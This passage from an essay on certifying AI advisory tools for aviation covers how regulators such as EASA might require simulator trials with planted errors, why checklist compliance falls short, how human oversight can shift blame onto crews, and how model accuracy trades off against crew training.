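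Pilots' associations mostly want stricter limits. The European Cockpit Association wants to keep black-box systems out of aircraft and control rooms, and IFALPA wants trust to match what a system can do. Their members may well agree with the general direction, since most of the volunteers who answered EASA's survey wanted more regulation. Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* lists accountability among the respondents' main concerns.

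Manufacturers complain mainly about differences between authorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, want one standard that both EASA and the FAA accept. They warn that without it, companies may have to certify the same system twice, and the cost could keep useful AI out of aircraft. Until a common standard exists, they would like the authorities to publish more detailed expectations for common uses.

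A company with a product to sell has an obvious interest in cheaper approval, but this one asked for detailed guidelines rather than for none. The JARVIS developers also wanted clear guidelines, including on which data about operators they may record and store, so that they would not build features that later turned out to be illegal.

The manufacturers' recommendations cover standards, mutual recognition and joint pilot projects, but do not address how to test a crew's decisions. Even a single worldwide approval process could therefore approve a tool whose advice leads crews to fly into fog.

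### Requirements that nobody can fail

Many guideline items use words such as "appropriate", "relevant" and "clear". An applicant can argue that nearly any screen is clear, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. EASA's objective on valid explanations has no method of compliance, so it is hard to say what would count as failing it.

CS 25.1302 is just as general, and EASA and manufacturers have worked with it for almost 20 years. General wording can work when an experienced assessor looks at the product, an accepted method supports the requirement, and pilots try the equipment before approval. It also lets an authority object to a bad design that nobody foresaw. A rule that fixed the size of the fog symbol would be easy to enforce, but it would give the authority no grounds to object to a tool that leaves out traffic.

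But certification teams have decades of experience with confusing knobs and displays and very little with advice from opaque models, so a measurable result would help them assess that advice. Suppose a rule required applicants to show, with 95% confidence, that crews using the adviser reject at least 80% of planted errors. An applicant could meet this requirement by giving 14 crews one planted error each, if all 14 rejected it. If the true rejection rate were 80%, that would happen only 4.4% of the time (0.8^14).

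This small test would also reject many good tools. If crews really caught 90% of the errors, all 14 would catch theirs only about 23% of the time. A test that such a tool would usually pass needs roughly 80 to 100 crews. Giving each crew several planted errors would reduce the number of crews needed, but crews grow suspicious after the first error, which makes the later ones less realistic. Ternus had 18 pilots and Zhang and colleagues had 32, so a firm pass mark would require far larger trials than anyone has run on these tools.

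### Checklists in place of simulator trials

With such expensive trials, a company has a reason to prefer paperwork. It can match each of EASA's objectives to its own screens and mark them all as met without having a pilot try the tool. EASA seems aware of this risk, since it says that the themes of its framework work best together and not "as separate checklists". But the special condition still has applicants show compliance objective by objective, which can easily become a checklist.

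Reviewing a design on paper is still worthwhile. An engineer with a checklist can notice in an afternoon that the forecast has no time on it, or that the crew can't reach the original report, and it would waste simulator time to discover this with 20 pilots. But a paper review might not have caught the Hanover problem. The researchers had told the pilots what the tool considered, so a reviewer could have ticked "limits disclosed", and most of the pilots with recommendations would still have overlooked the traffic.

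A sensible rule would require a system to pass the checklist before simulator testing, and would never let the checklist replace that testing. HFES's recommendation to test with representative users in realistic conditions comes closest to this, but it is voluntary. EASA could adopt the idea without requiring a new kind of evidence, since manufacturers already use simulator and flight evaluations to show compliance with CS 25.1302.

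### A human in the loop to take the blame

If the A320 crew follows the adviser to C and runs short of fuel in the fog, the manufacturer can point out that the captain made the decision. If the crew rejects the advice and lands badly at B, someone will ask why the captain ignored a certified system. On this view, human oversight exists mainly to give the manufacturer and the airline someone to blame, and guidelines worsen this by documenting that the captain could have objected.

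The objection is partly right. One pilot whom Storath and colleagues interviewed already planned to show a judge a screenshot of the tool's recommendation. The developers in JARVIS also asked who is responsible for the outcome if automation fails. The FAA's roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, places accountability with a system's designers and developers. That principle is clear, but it doesn't cover how a court should divide the fault between a designer and a captain who both made mistakes.

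Relying on a human in the loop can also weaken the technical case for safety. Collins's altitude adviser could start at level D, near the bottom of the scale, because it only recommends and the pilot is always there to decide. This seems fair for cruising altitudes, but the maker of a diversion adviser might use the same reasoning. If its tool is wrong once in 100 cases and it assumes that crews catch 90% of the errors, it would expect a wrong decision once in 1,000 cases. If crews catch only 25%, the share of pilots given recommendations who thought of the traffic at Hanover, a wrong decision would occur about once in 133 cases. The captain would take the blame for seven and a half times as many errors as the manufacturer predicted.

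Guidelines can address this part of the problem by giving a manufacturer credit for human checking only to the extent that trials have measured it. EASA proposes something similar for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without that check. EASA also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, which it would not be if a crew had four minutes to complete a five-minute check.

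Courts and legislators, not guidelines on screen design, decide who pays damages or loses a licence. Recording what the tool displayed, as EASA wants, would at least let investigators see whether the captain had a fair chance of noticing the error.

### Better models, more training or no tool at all

A manufacturer with a limited budget might do more good by improving the model than by improving its explanations. The crew that rarely overrides follows 88 of 90 correct recommendations and catches two of ten wrong ones, so it makes 90 good decisions in 100. Halving the tool's errors, so that it is right 95 times in 100, would raise this to about 94 if the crew's habits stayed the same. A better design that helped the crew catch six of the ten errors, with no change to the model, would also raise it to 94.

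Catching more of a model's errors helps less as the model improves. With a tool that is right 99 times in 100, the same improvement in catching errors would raise the number of good decisions only from 97.0 to 97.4 in 100. Most of the remaining bad decisions would come from rejecting good advice, so a guideline that mainly encouraged doubt could do harm. But it is hard to prove that a diversion adviser is right 99 times in 100, and one with a good average may still do poorly in storms.

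Halldale quotes a view from the training sector that crew training is another essential aspect of safe operations. The sector has an interest in promoting training, but Skitka's results and the studies of tools with known weaknesses also give some support to crew training. Training works best when the design gives pilots information they can act on. For example, a crew that has learned to distrust the adviser in storms can use that knowledge only if the screen shows that a storm has affected the ranking.

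Refusing to deploy a tool is right when nobody can show that crews decide better with it. EASA already refuses machine-learned components at the two strictest assurance levels. But if crews would choose the right airport in 80 of every 100 diversions unaided and in 90 with the tool, refusing it leads to ten more bad choices. An authority can't tell whether a tool improves decisions without a trial that compares crews with and without it, and none of EASA's objectives on explanations requires such a trial.
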